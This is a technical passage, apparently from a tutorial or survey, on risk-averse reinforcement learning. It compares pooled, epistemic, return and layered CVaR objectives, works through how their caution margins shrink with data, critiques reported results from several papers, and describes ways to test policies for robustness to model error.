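These weights are harder to interpret than CVaR levels. Under the normal formula, a weight of 1.755 corresponds to a level of 0.1, but a weight of 5, the largest in the plant tests, corresponds to a level below one in a million. Unlike CVaR, a standard deviation also counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk.

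Separate weights on noise and model doubt are useful only if the model separates the two correctly. The networks in these experiments have a posterior over their parameters and a random input that represents noise. In *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), a common approximation that treats the unknowns as independent fitted the training data well when used to train such networks, but it split the uncertainty between noise and doubt less accurately than a more exact sampling method. A good fit therefore does not show that the two weights act on the right quantities.

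### Seeking doubt while avoiding noise

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, take opposite attitudes to the two sources. Their planner uses an ensemble of neural networks and adds this term to the cost of a plan:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(w_A\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}^{A}_t}\;-\;w_E\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}^{E}_t}\Big).$$

$\mathrm{Var}^{A}_t$ is the average noise variance that the networks predict. $\mathrm{Var}^{E}_t$ measures how much the networks disagree about both the mean and the variance of the next state. The planner computes $\mathrm{Var}^{E}_t$ along trajectories of mean predictions instead of randomly sampled ones, to keep noise from affecting the measured disagreement. The minus sign makes disagreement a reward, so the planner visits places where it lacks data.

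The clearest test is a maze with three bridges over lava. The upper bridge has walls but is the longest route. The lower one is shorter and has no walls. The middle one is the shortest, but random gusts of wind can blow the agent off. Without the bonus for disagreement, the agent settled on the lower bridge and collected little data elsewhere. Adding the bonus made it explore much more of the maze. A bonus for total uncertainty could have kept drawing the agent back to the windy bridge, because the wind stays unpredictable no matter how often the agent visits.

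The researchers then used a model trained on this broader data to compare planners over 50 runs. A planner that only minimised average cost reached the goal in 58% of runs, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. A noise penalty raised this to as much as 96%, but a very large penalty made the agent so cautious that it moved only slowly.

The bonus helped while the agent was collecting data, and the noise penalty helped later, once the model was good. The maze therefore shows why an agent should not avoid all uncertainty, but it does not show that seeking model doubt is safe where a single fall would destroy the robot. For hard safety limits, Vlastelica and colleagues return to pooling noise and model doubt. Their planner heavily penalises any plan whose predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a threshold, whichever is responsible.

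### Two CVaRs in one recursion

Layered CVaR keeps noise and model doubt separate without reducing either to a standard deviation. Han and colleagues motivate it with the example of a policymaker and the poorest 5% of earners, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose two income distributions are equally likely. In the first, the poorest 5% earn 4,000 a year and the next 5% earn 12,000. In the second, these groups earn 8,000 and 20,000. Half of the poorest 5% of the blended population come from each distribution, so the pooled CVaR is 6,000. The layered CVaR with an outer level of 0.5 is 4,000, the figure for the worse distribution.

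The policymaker can afford one of two programmes. The first would raise the figure from 4,000 to 6,000 if the first distribution is true, and the second would raise it from 8,000 to 11,000 if the second distribution is true. A policymaker using pooled CVaR would choose the second programme, which scores 7,500 against 7,000, while one using layered CVaR would choose the first, which scores 6,000 against 4,000.

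For sequential problems, Han and colleagues apply an inner risk measure to the next state and an outer one to the model. Any coherent risk measure can fill either role. With CVaR in both, written for rewards, the Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta^{M\sim\mu}\Big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{s'\sim M}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the current posterior. If $\alpha = 1$, the inner CVaR becomes an average and the equation reduces to Wang and Zhou's. If the posterior contains only one model, it reduces to nested return CVaR. As with Wang and Zhou's equation, repeated application converges to a single solution.

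To evaluate the right-hand side for one action, the algorithm draws models from the posterior. For each model, it sorts the possible next states by value and averages the worst fraction $\alpha$. It then takes the mean of the worst fraction $\beta$ of these averages. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and five sampled models give success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the inner CVaRs are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. With $\beta = 0.4$, the outer CVaR is the average of the worst two, which is 1.

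| Inner level $\alpha$ | Outer level $\beta$ | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The full algorithm alternates between learning about the environment and planning:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, occasionally choosing a random action.
2. Update the posterior with the observed transitions.
3. Apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, starting from the previous values, until they barely change.
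4. Adopt the resulting policy and start the next stage.

The random actions ensure that the algorithm keeps collecting data on every state and action, as long as every state can be reached from every other. The posterior then converges to the true model, and the outer CVaR stops affecting the result. The inner CVaR still applies, so the preference for caution about noise remains permanently after the caution about the model has disappeared.

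### Coin tosses and stock levels

Han and colleagues first show what the inner level does when the true probabilities are known. In their coin game, an agent sees how many heads came up in ten tosses and bets on whether the next ten will produce more or fewer. It can also abstain. A correct bet wins 1, while a wrong bet or a tie loses 1. Each coin lands heads 60% of the time. These are the policies that they report:

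| Inner level | Bets on more heads after | Abstains after | Bets on fewer heads after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5 heads | 6 heads | 7 to 10 heads |
| 0.5 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 7 | 8 to 10 |

The pattern arises because a bet that loses with probability $q \le \alpha$ has a CVaR of $1 - 2q/\alpha$, so a single bet is worth taking only if $q$ is below $\alpha/2$. The last row of the table does not fit the stated odds. At level 0.2 the limit is 10%, but a bet on fewer heads after eight heads loses 17% of the time, while a bet on more heads after three loses only 5% of the time. The agent should abstain after 4 to 8 heads, even when later rounds are included. The table is still right that stricter levels generally lead to fewer bets.

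In the second problem, a shop can stock up to ten units, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. The shop pays 3 whenever it orders, 1 for each unit left over and 2 for each unit of unmet demand. A manager who minimises average cost restocks to 8 units when 2 or fewer remain. Using CVaR to be cautious about luck changes only when the manager orders. The manager still restocks to 8, but does so when 4 or fewer units remain with CVaR at 0.5, and when 5 or fewer remain with CVaR at 0.2. Distributionally robust methods are cautious about the model, planning for the worst one within a fixed distance of a reference model. One of these methods also changes how much the manager orders, restocking to 7 units instead of 8.

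Han and colleagues then had the algorithm learn both problems from scratch. They averaged the results over 50 runs, each with 20 stages of 100 steps. The inner measure was the mean or CVaR at 0.5, and the outer measure was the mean or CVaR at 0.6. With every combination, the algorithm converged to the optimal policy for the training environment. Two distributionally robust methods did not, because they kept planning for the worst case. The layered algorithm also learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and iterated CVaR, which learns a nested return CVaR without an outer layer. However, it repeated its value updates many times in each stage, while the competing methods made one update per step, so part of its advantage came from extra computation.

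To test robustness, the researchers ran the policy from every stage under changed probabilities. They varied the chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.9 and shifted the shop's demand towards high or low values, recording the worst result for each range of changes. An outer CVaR gave lower worst-case costs than an outer mean. Over most of the 20 stages, the layered algorithm did better than Q-learning and iterated CVaR.

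The comparison with the distributionally robust methods was more mixed. The layered algorithm performed better in the shop. In the coin game, it performed better when the odds changed only slightly, because a policy that was nearly optimal in training stayed nearly optimal. When the odds changed a lot, all the methods performed about equally. The distributionally robust methods did best when the change matched the range they allowed for, and only after they had converged.

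An outer level of 0.6 is mild, so these results provide little evidence about strict levels. The objective also doesn't match the test. The posterior describes doubt about the training coin, and after enough tosses it nearly rules out a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. The outer CVaR then offers almost no protection if someone later swaps the coin. Han and colleagues suggest stopping training early to preserve robustness. This keeps the posterior wide, but its width still reflects how much data is missing, not how much the coin might change.

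### Hedging two options

Han and colleagues also applied their framework to stock options. The seller of a call option must pay the buyer if a stock index ends the year above an agreed price. To offset this risk, the seller holds between 0 and 1 unit of the index, in steps of 0.1, and adjusts the holding every month. The index's growth rate and volatility are uncertain, so the algorithm updates its posterior over them before each adjustment. The benchmark is the hedge from the Black–Scholes formula, the classical method for pricing options. The table gives the seller's total loss in yuan on two Chinese indexes.

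| Method | CSI 300 | SSE 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer CVaR, inner mean | 401.23 | 189.86 |
| Outer mean, inner mean | 95.62 | 98.95 |
| Black–Scholes | 454.86 | 253.25 |

The policy with an outer CVaR lost about four times as much as the policy with two means on the CSI 300, and about twice as much on the SSE 50. These results don't show that the caution was a mistake, because each comes from a single price history. They also aren't independent, since both cover June 2023 to June 2024 in the same national market. A cautious hedge is supposed to cost more in most years and save money in bad ones, so evaluating it requires the distribution of losses over many years or simulated price paths.

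The policy with two means is also barely a hedge. The payment to the buyer does not depend on how much of the index the seller holds, so the expected cost is linear in the holding. The best choice is to hold everything if the posterior predicts a rise and nothing if it predicts a fall. The policy's small losses may only mean that this bet on the market's direction went well that year. Neither learned policy uses an inner CVaR, so the table does not test two layers of caution.

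### Planning for what the agent will learn

Han and colleagues hold the posterior fixed while they plan. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, instead make it part of the state, as Lin and colleagues do, but with a risk measure on both layers. In terms of rewards, their recursion is

$$V_t(s,\mu)=\max_a\,\rho^{\text{out}}_{M\sim\mu}\Big(\rho^{\text{in}}_{s'\sim M}\big[r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\big]\Big),$$

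where $\mu'$ is the posterior after the next observation. The risk measures can be means, VaRs, CVaRs or worst cases, and they can change over time. With two means, the problem is an ordinary Bayes-adaptive MDP. An inner mean with an outer CVaR gives Lin and colleagues' method, and an inner mean with an outer worst case gives distributionally robust planning.

One example from Ma and colleagues is a share that rose on two of five days. The observed frequency suggests a 40% chance of a rise, but a 50% chance explains the data almost as well. A planner could assume the worst value between 30% and 60%, which is 60% for someone who loses money when the price rises. Ma and colleagues consider this too conservative because a 60% chance explains the data less well than 40% does. They recommend weighting all the possibilities with the posterior, which is Beta(3, 4) for a uniform prior.

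Whether this is less conservative depends on the outer level. The Beta(3, 4) posterior puts 18% of its probability above 60%, and in its worst tenth the chance of a rise is above two thirds. An outer CVaR at level 0.1 is therefore more pessimistic than the worst case that Ma and colleagues reject.

Ma and colleagues keep the computation manageable by placing a grid over the few parameters that describe the posterior, such as the two parameters of a Beta distribution. In a betting problem, their method's results were more robust and less variable than those of standard risk-averse and distributionally robust planning, particularly with few historical records.

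### Choosing the two levels

The inner level should depend on how much harm a bad episode would do. If one bad season would bankrupt the farm, a low $\alpha$ makes sense however good the model is. If the losses are spread over thousands of customers, the noise averages out and $\alpha$ can be close to 1.

The outer level $\beta$ depends on how much harm a persistent model error would do and whether anyone can correct it. A policy that runs unchanged on a thousand machines needs a lower $\beta$ than one that someone reviews every week. Scarce data alone is not a reason to lower $\beta$, because it already widens the posterior and increases the margin, so lowering $\beta$ as well would count the scarcity twice. If checks on held-out data show that the posterior is too narrow, widening it is more direct than lowering $\beta$.

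The levels also need to be chosen together. Suppose returns are normal and noise and model doubt have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. With both levels at 0.1, the layered margin is $2 \times 1.755\sigma = 3.51\sigma$. Pooled CVaR at 0.1 has a margin of $2.48\sigma$, and its level would have to fall to about 0.017 to match the layered margin. Setting both layered levels to about 0.26 gives the same margin as pooled CVaR at 0.1.

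Applying both layers at every step makes the margin much larger. In the earlier delivery route with 100 segments, suppose independent noise adds a standard deviation of one minute per segment, as model doubt does. With both levels at 0.1, a static layered CVaR adds 35 minutes to the expected journey time, while the nested version adds 351.

When both levels are strict, the agent may reject actions it would accept if only one were. In the example with five models, suppose a safe alternative is worth 3. The uncertain action is worth 5.5 with only the outer CVaR and 4 with only the inner one, so the agent would choose it in either case. With both, the action is worth 1, and the agent chooses the safe alternative.

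A strict inner level can also make the evidence irrelevant. In a single round of the earlier bet, the return CVaR at 0.1 is −1 in every model where the chance of losing is at least 10%. If every plausible model meets that condition, the outer CVaR averages identical values and equals −1 for any $\beta$, however many rounds the gambler has seen.

Strict levels also make the objective harder to estimate. If a planner simulates 100 episodes in each of 100 models, an estimate with both levels at 0.1 uses only the worst 10 episodes in each of the worst 10 models, or 100 out of 10,000. Han and colleagues' bound on how much real data is enough for a near-optimal policy contains a term that grows as $1/(\alpha^2\beta^2)$. This term is 10,000 times as large with both levels at 0.1 as with both at 1. Since this is an upper bound, the algorithm may need far less data in practice.

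When a cautious agent refuses to act, the planner can recompute the values twice, setting a different level to 1 each time. If removing the outer CVaR changes the decision, more data may change it too. If the agent still refuses after thousands of relevant observations, the posterior is probably narrow, and only a higher $\alpha$ or a less risky action will help.

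## Working out how each margin shrinks as data accumulates

How long a cautious agent keeps refusing an action depends on which CVaR it uses, because the margin between the expected return and the CVaR changes differently in each case. With epistemic CVaR, the margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, while with return CVaR it settles at a constant. Pooled CVaR keeps a constant margin for noise, and its extra margin for model uncertainty disappears quickly, often before the uncertainty itself is small.

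### Deriving the three rates

Suppose one unknown number $\theta$ describes the model, such as the gambler's win probability, and $n$ observations bear on it. For large $n$ the posterior is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $\tau/\sqrt n$, where $\tau$ does not depend on $n$. (For a Beta posterior whose parameters sum to $n$, the variance is exactly $p(1-p)/(n+1)$, with $p$ the posterior mean.) Over such a narrow range, the expected return $J(\theta)$ is nearly a straight line with slope $J'$. Its standard deviation is therefore about $|J'|\tau/\sqrt n$, and the normal formula gives

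$$\text{epistemic margin}\;\approx\; k_\alpha\,\frac{|J'|\,\tau}{\sqrt n},\qquad k_\alpha=\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

Halving the margin takes four times as much data. A stricter level makes $k_\alpha$ larger but leaves the rate alone.

Ma and colleagues prove that the error in a layered value can fall faster, as $1/n$, under conditions they call mild. But one of those conditions, that the slope is zero at the true parameter, is restrictive. In the 100-round bet, an error of 0.01 in the win probability always changes the expected return by 2, so the slope is not zero and the slower rate applies.

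Return CVaR has a margin of $k_\alpha a$, where $a$ is the standard deviation of the return within one model. More data improves the estimate of $a$ but doesn't shrink $a$ itself, which is a property of the environment. In the bet, the margin is 17.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$ if the win probability is 0.6. With little data, the estimated return CVaR varies widely but is not systematically low. Its standard deviation around the true value of 2.8 is about 32 across datasets of ten rounds and about 3 across datasets of 1,000 rounds.

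For pooled CVaR, write the variance of the return as $a^2+s^2/n$, where $s^2/n$ is the part due to doubt about the model. The margin exceeds the noise margin by

$$k_\alpha\Big(\sqrt{a^2+\tfrac{s^2}{n}}-a\Big)=k_\alpha\,\frac{s^2/n}{\sqrt{a^2+s^2/n}+a}\;\approx\;k_\alpha\,\frac{s^2}{2an}.$$

The approximation holds once $s^2/n$ is small compared with $a^2$. From then on, ten times as much data cuts the extra margin by a factor of ten but the epistemic margin by only a factor of 3.2. Without noise, $a$ is zero and the extra margin equals the epistemic margin, $k_\alpha s/\sqrt n$. The noise therefore changes the rate, through the same square root as in the penalty of 1R2R.

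The table reruns the bet with more data, keeping the posterior mean at 0.6 and the level at 0.1.

| Posterior | Epistemic margin | Return margin | Pooled margin | Pooled margin minus return margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(6, 4) | 51.8 | 17.2 | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Beta(60, 40) | 17.1 | 17.2 | 24.2 | 7.0 |
| Beta(600, 400) | 5.4 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 0.83 |
| Beta(6000, 4000) | 1.7 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 0.08 |

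Under Beta(600, 400), the epistemic CVaR is 14.6, the pooled CVaR is 2.0 and the return CVaR is 2.8. The pooled CVaR is now almost the same as the return CVaR, although the expected return is still uncertain by about ±3.

In this bet, $s^2/a^2$ equals the number of rounds $H$, so the extra margin is about $H/(2n)$ times the noise margin. With 100 rounds and 1,000 observations, the extra margin is about 5% of the noise margin. The fast rate therefore starts only when there are clearly more observations than rounds.

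Noise in individual returns can hide doubt about the model. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two suppliers, and the profit on a single order has a standard deviation of 10 for both. The buyer has records of 1,000 orders from the established supplier and ten from a newcomer. At level 0.1, pooled CVaR penalizes the newcomer by 0.85 more than the established supplier, so the buyer switches once the newcomer's average profit looks 0.9 higher. With epistemic CVaR, the difference is 5.0. Pooled CVaR may be sensible for a single order, but not for a contract covering a thousand orders.

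### How long each objective keeps refusing the bet

The rates also give the number of observations each criterion needs before it accepts a bet. Suppose the posterior mean stays at 0.6 as data accumulates. At level 0.1, return CVaR accepts the 100-round bet immediately, epistemic CVaR accepts it after about 75 observations, and pooled CVaR accepts it after about 280. These counts include the observations that the prior is worth.

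With both levels at 0.1, layered CVaR needs roughly 4,000 observations before the gambler starts playing. It adds the noise and epistemic margins, so noise does not mask epistemic uncertainty. Under Beta(600, 400), the noise margin is 17.2 and the epistemic margin is 5.4, which puts the layered CVaR at about −2.6. The gambler with the pooled objective is already playing by then. Layered CVaR takes so long because the noise margin leaves only 2.8 of the expected return, and the epistemic margin has to shrink below that.

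Ma and colleagues prove that in their recursion, too, only the caution about noise remains once the posterior has concentrated on the true model. The actions also converge to those optimal for the true model with that caution.

### A theorem for problems with many states

A real problem has many unknown probabilities and a different amount of data on each. Wang and Zhou cover this case in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, for the nested epistemic CVaR in which the posterior stays fixed during planning. Let $V$ list the true expected return of a policy from each state, and let $V^\psi$ list the cautious values under the posterior $\psi$. With levels converted (theirs is one minus the $\alpha$ used here), the theorem is

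$$\sqrt N\,(I-\gamma P)\,(V^\psi-V)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathcal N\big(-\gamma k_\alpha\sigma,\ \mathrm{diag}(\gamma^2\sigma^2)\big),\qquad \sigma_s^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{s'}[V(s')]}{\bar n_s}.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of observed transitions, $\bar n_s$ is the fraction of them that start in state $s$ and take the policy's action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ is the true matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. The variance in $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the next state's value, starting from $s$. The arrow means that the distribution of the left-hand side over possible datasets approaches the normal distribution on the right as $N$ grows.

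Solving for the cautious value gives

$$V^\psi\approx V-\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt N}\,(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\big(k_\alpha\sigma-\sigma Z\big),$$

with an independent standard normal $Z$ for each state. The paper's own version, its equation (7), puts a minus sign in front of a quantity that is already negative. Taken literally, it would place the cautious value above the true one on average. The theorem and the discussion around it both have the cautious value below, so the printed sign is a slip, but someone who copies the equation into code will get an optimistic planner.

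The matrix $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ adds up discounted future visits. If $w_s$ is the discounted number of times that the policy expects to be in state $s$, and $N_s$ is the number of relevant observations there, the average margin from a given starting state is

$$\gamma\,k_\alpha\sum_s w_s\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}_{s'}[V(s')]}{\sqrt{N_s}} .$$

The margin depends on the number of transitions recorded from each state, so the dataset's total size can mislead. A dataset of a million transitions may contain 100,000 from one state and ten from another. For the same $w_s$ and the same spread of next values, the state with ten observations contributes a hundred times as much to the margin. If the policy itself collected the data, this rarely matters at the start of an episode, because the policy seldom visits states with few records. It matters a great deal when one policy collected the data and a different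 one goes directly to the poorly recorded state.

The discount factor affects the margin through the weights, which sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the same counts and spreads, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the margin about eleven times as large, and shrinking it to its original size takes over a hundred times as much data.

The theorem also gives the chance that the cautious value is too high. The $Z$ term accounts for the possibility that the data were lucky. If all the uncertainty comes from one state, the cautious value exceeds the true one whenever $Z$ exceeds $k_\alpha$, which happens in 4% of datasets at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 21% at $\alpha = 0.5$. These percentages do not depend on $N$, because the margin and the error shrink at the same rate. When many states contribute, their margins add up but their errors partly cancel, so overestimates are rarer.

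The proof assumes that the transitions from each state and action are independent, and that the number of observations of the policy's action in every state grows in proportion to $N$. It also assumes known rewards and a Dirichlet prior with all parameters at 1, although Wang and Zhou note that other positive priors would also work. Finally, it assumes that the policy is fixed in advance. A planner that uses the same data to search for the best policy will tend to pick one whose errors are favourable, so its chance of an overestimate is probably above 4%.

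### Falling through the ice

Wang and Zhou checked the theorem on Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a player crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes. A move goes in the intended direction half the time and sideways otherwise. A player who falls into a hole escapes with probability $p_h$ at each attempt. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and restarts the game from a random cell. The discount factor is 0.8.

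For the check, the optimal policy generated one long trajectory with $p_h = 0.1$, and the researchers estimated each transition probability separately. They repeated this 500 times for each of four dataset sizes between 10,000 and a million transitions. At the state they examined, the distribution of the error multiplied by $\sqrt N$ approached the predicted normal distribution as $N$ grew. Because the data came from a single trajectory, the result also suggests that the independence assumption is not critical. But even the smallest dataset averages 625 transitions per cell, and cautious planners matter most when there are far fewer.

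Wang and Zhou also let an agent learn the game while playing it. Every ten steps, the agent draws $1/\alpha$ models (rounded up) from its posterior, plans with the CVaR over those models, plays, and updates the posterior. They measured regret, the total expected return lost compared with the best policy, for $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 over 500 runs. The middle column of the table is calculated separately, using the stated discount factor, and compares the time spent in a hole with the single step needed to leave an ordinary cell.

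| Chance of escape per attempt | Later reward lost to a fall | Level with the lowest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.2 |

The best CVaR level is stricter when the penalty for falling is larger. When the penalty is small, a hole can lie on a useful shortcut, and the agent learns from falling in how easy it is to get out. The levels 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 all beat Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one model from the posterior and plans as if it were true.

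In this experiment, however, the choice of level changes both how cautious the agent is and how much it explores at random. With $1/\alpha$ draws, the estimated CVaR is the lowest of the drawn values. At level 0.5 that is the lower of two, which fluctuates a lot and makes the agent try different things. At level 0.01 it is the lowest of a hundred, which hardly fluctuates. Part of the apparent effect of caution therefore comes from less random exploration. For $p_h = 0.1$, lowering the level from 0.1 to 0.01 also lengthened a run from 34 to 253 seconds and improved the result only slightly.

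To choose the best level, the agent's designer would need to know how dangerous the holes are, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

### A gambler with 5, 10 or 100 records

Lin and colleagues varied the amount of data in a betting problem. A gambler plays six rounds and stakes up to 5 in each, winning twice the stake or losing it. Betting is profitable on average if the win probability is above one third. The true probability is 0.45, so staking 5 every time earns 10.5 on average. The researchers drew 100 datasets of each size, computed a policy from each, and evaluated it under the true probability. The table shows the average profit, with the variance across datasets in brackets.

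| Policy | 5 records | 10 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated win rate | 5.88 (54.12) | 6.30 (26.46) | 9.45 (9.92) |
| Nested CVaR, worst 60% of models | 7.83 (14.67) | 8.82 (9.92) | 9.26 (7.51) |
| Nested worst case | 2.12 (6.66) | 2.38 (7.02) | 1.15 (3.42) |
| Distributionally robust | 0.10 (1.09) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

With five or ten records, the CVaR policy earns more, and its earnings depend less on which records the gambler got. At 100 records the two policies are nearly equal, with the one based on the estimate earning slightly more. The pattern is similar when the true win probability is 0.55, where the variance falls from 46.92 to 6.92 for the estimate-based policy and from 15.05 to 5.90 for the CVaR policy.

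The variance of 54.12 looks like a mistake. The gambler who trusts the estimate either stakes 5 throughout or never bets, so the true expected profit is either 10.5 or 0. No mixture of those two values has a variance above about 28. An average of 5.88 means the gambler bets in 56 of the 100 datasets, which gives a variance of 27.2. The same calculation reproduces the other two variances in that row exactly, with bets in 60 and 90 datasets. If 27.2 is the correct figure, five extra records hardly reduced the variance, and the improvement came between 10 and 100 records.

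At 100 records, the figures also imply that the estimated win rate fell below one third in ten of the 100 datasets, but with a true rate of 0.45 this should happen in about one. The table therefore probably exaggerates how long the trouble with small samples lasts. The decline in the CVaR policy's variance also doesn't test the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, because it measures how decisions vary, and a decision changes only when an estimate crosses a threshold.

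The worst-case version did not bet any more aggressively with 100 records. A Beta posterior gives some density to every win probability between 0 and 1, however many rounds the gambler has seen, so the worst case is always a gambler who never wins. Strictly, such a gambler should never bet, so the small profits in the table probably come from the grid used to approximate the posterior.

Data can overcome the margin at any level $\alpha$ above zero, however small, but not at $\alpha = 0$. At a level of one in a million, $k_\alpha$ is 4.95, and by the normal formula the gambler would start betting after roughly 450 records. Worst-case protection fades only if the worst case is taken over a set that narrows with the data, like the credal ranges for crash probabilities in the driving task.

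### Data that never reaches the doubtful states

All of these rates assume that $n$ grows for the state-action pairs that matter. A pair without observations keeps its prior. Han and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the layered value, and the pair with the least accurate posterior determines that bound, so one unvisited pair can keep it from shrinking. Their estimate of how much data is enough grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, which matches the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, and in inverse proportion to how often the agent visits the rarest pair. If the agent visits that pair once in 1,000 steps instead of once in 100, it needs ten times as much data.

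Random actions shrink the margins of neglected actions slowly. If an agent with four actions acts at random 10% of the time, it tries each neglected action on 2.5% of its visits, and the margin for that action is 6.3 times as large as it would be if the agent always took it. Han and colleagues require the rate of random actions to stay above some positive minimum. If an agent instead acts at random with probability $1/t$ on its $t$-th visit to a state, it takes about 14 random actions in a million visits, or three or four tries of each action. The margin for a neglected action is then still about as large as it was near the start.

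With a fixed offline dataset, $n$ stops growing. Training longer and simulating more trajectories reduce numerical error but add no real observations, so the posterior should stay just as wide. Similarly, a robot that never sends its experience back for retraining keeps the same epistemic margin however long it operates. If another policy keeps supplying data, the posterior converges only for the state-action pairs that policy keeps visiting.

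Caution can also keep an agent from collecting the data that would correct that caution, as it did for the agent that never tried option B. Meanwhile, the margin keeps shrinking for the actions the agent does take, which makes them look even better. Wang and Zhou point out that always following the best policy for the current posterior leads to this kind of under-exploration, which is one reason their agent uses so few draws.

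The drawback appeared in a simpler task, where an algorithm repeatedly chose among ten options whose average payoffs depended on the circumstances. Level 0.1 had the lowest regret after about 50,000 choices but the highest after 200,000. Levels 0.5 and 0.2 did better than Thompson sampling. Avoiding uncertain options reduced losses early on, but the losses from leaving those options unexamined grew over time.

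### Margins that shrink around a wrong answer

If the true model lies outside the family that the posterior covers, the margin still shrinks as data accumulates, but the error remains. Lin and colleagues list their reliance on a parametric family as a limitation. Suppose a shop sells an average of 15 units on a weekday and 32.5 on a weekend day, or 20 a day overall. A model with a single Poisson rate converges to 20. After a thousand days, the posterior standard deviation of that rate is 0.14, and the highest-demand tenth of the posterior averages only 20.25. The epistemic margin is then close to zero, but the shop will run out every weekend.

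With a milder misfit, the model gets the average right but the width of the posterior wrong. In the earlier example where daily demand has a variance of 60 instead of 20, the posterior is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt 3$ at every sample size. The true average therefore lies beyond the CVaR at level 0.1 in about 16% of datasets instead of 4%, however much data each contains. Checking predictions on held-out days would reveal either misfit, but the width of the posterior would not.

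A changing environment produces the same false confidence. Suppose the gambler's posterior is Beta(600, 400) and the win probability then drops to 0.4 without warning. A gambler who updates after each round and plays only while the epistemic CVaR of the next 100 rounds is positive will continue for about 640 rounds and lose roughly 130 in total, because the thousand old observations make the posterior slow to change.

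If the gambler used only the last 100 rounds, the losses would end after about seven rounds on average. But $n$ could never exceed 100, so the epistemic margin would stay near 17. Even if the game had not changed, chance variation in those rounds would make the gambler refuse almost 40% of the time. How much old data to discard therefore depends on how often the environment changes, and neither the posterior nor the level $\alpha$ contains that information.

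## Testing a trained policy for robustness to model error

A planner uses the same posterior to train its policy and to estimate the policy's CVaR, so an error in the posterior distorts both the policy and the estimate. Testing whether the policy tolerates model error requires running it in several different models. There are three ways to choose these models, and a good result means something different for each.

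### Three tests

A repeated-data test fixes one true model and draws many datasets from it. For each dataset, the tester builds the posterior, trains a policy and measures its expected return under the true model. Lin and colleagues tested their inventory and betting policies this way. Passing the test shows the method does not depend much on which data it happened to get, at least when that model is the true one.

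A different true model can reverse the ranking. Suppose a gambler sees eight trial rounds before deciding on the 100-round bet, with a uniform prior and a CVaR level of 0.1. The gambler plays after five or more wins under return CVaR, but needs at least seven under epistemic CVaR.

| True win probability | Return CVaR: plays in | Average result | Epistemic CVaR: plays in | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
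| 0.4 | 17% of datasets | −3.5 | 0.9% of datasets | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 59% of datasets | +11.9 | 11% of datasets | +2.1 |

The test should cover several true models, including some in which the risky option is good and some in which it is bad. If a researcher tests only at 0.6, where the risky option is good, epistemic CVaR will seem too cautious. Testing only at 0.4, where the option is bad, will make return CVaR seem to accept too much risk.

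A posterior test runs the fixed, trained policy in models drawn from the posterior. This mainly checks the optimisation. A policy trained for epistemic CVaR should have a better tail across these models than a risk-neutral policy, though usually a lower average. The draws must be new, because a policy tends to do better in the models used to train it. An ensemble has no further models to draw, but the tester can train extra networks on the same data and keep them out of policy training. Passing the test is evidence of robustness to model error only if the posterior is right.

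A shift test uses models to which the posterior gives zero or very low probability, such as ones with a heavier robot, higher demand or a delay that the simulator lacks. EPOpt's runs at torso masses missing from training were shift tests, as were Han and colleagues' runs with altered coins. Passing is evidence of robustness to the shifts tested and perhaps to similar ones. No CVaR objective guarantees a pass, because reweighting a model with probability zero leaves it at zero.

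A steady return in a single simulator does not show that a policy is robust to model error. Suppose a walking policy earns 3,000 on average over 1,000 simulated episodes, with a standard deviation of 20 and a standard error of only 0.6. The small spread shows that there is little noise in that simulator. But all 1,000 episodes share the same friction and mass, so an error in either can shift every return by a similar amount and leave the spread almost unchanged.

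### Measuring the two risks separately

A posterior test can measure noise and model doubt separately if the tester runs several episodes in each model:

1. Draw $K$ new models, and keep each one fixed throughout its episodes.
2. Run $R$ episodes in each model, and record the mean and variance of the returns.
3. Average the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of the $K$ means. This is a first estimate of the epistemic CVaR.
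4. Report the average variance within models as a measure of noise. For the return CVaR, run many more episodes in a typical model and in one of the worst.

The last step needs extra episodes because ten per model are too few to estimate the return CVaR at level 0.05. With only ten, the estimate would be the worst single return. A thousand episodes provide 50 returns in the tail to average.

Statisticians call this procedure nested simulation. Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, recommend it for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how many operators to employ at a call centre whose contract penalises slow answers.

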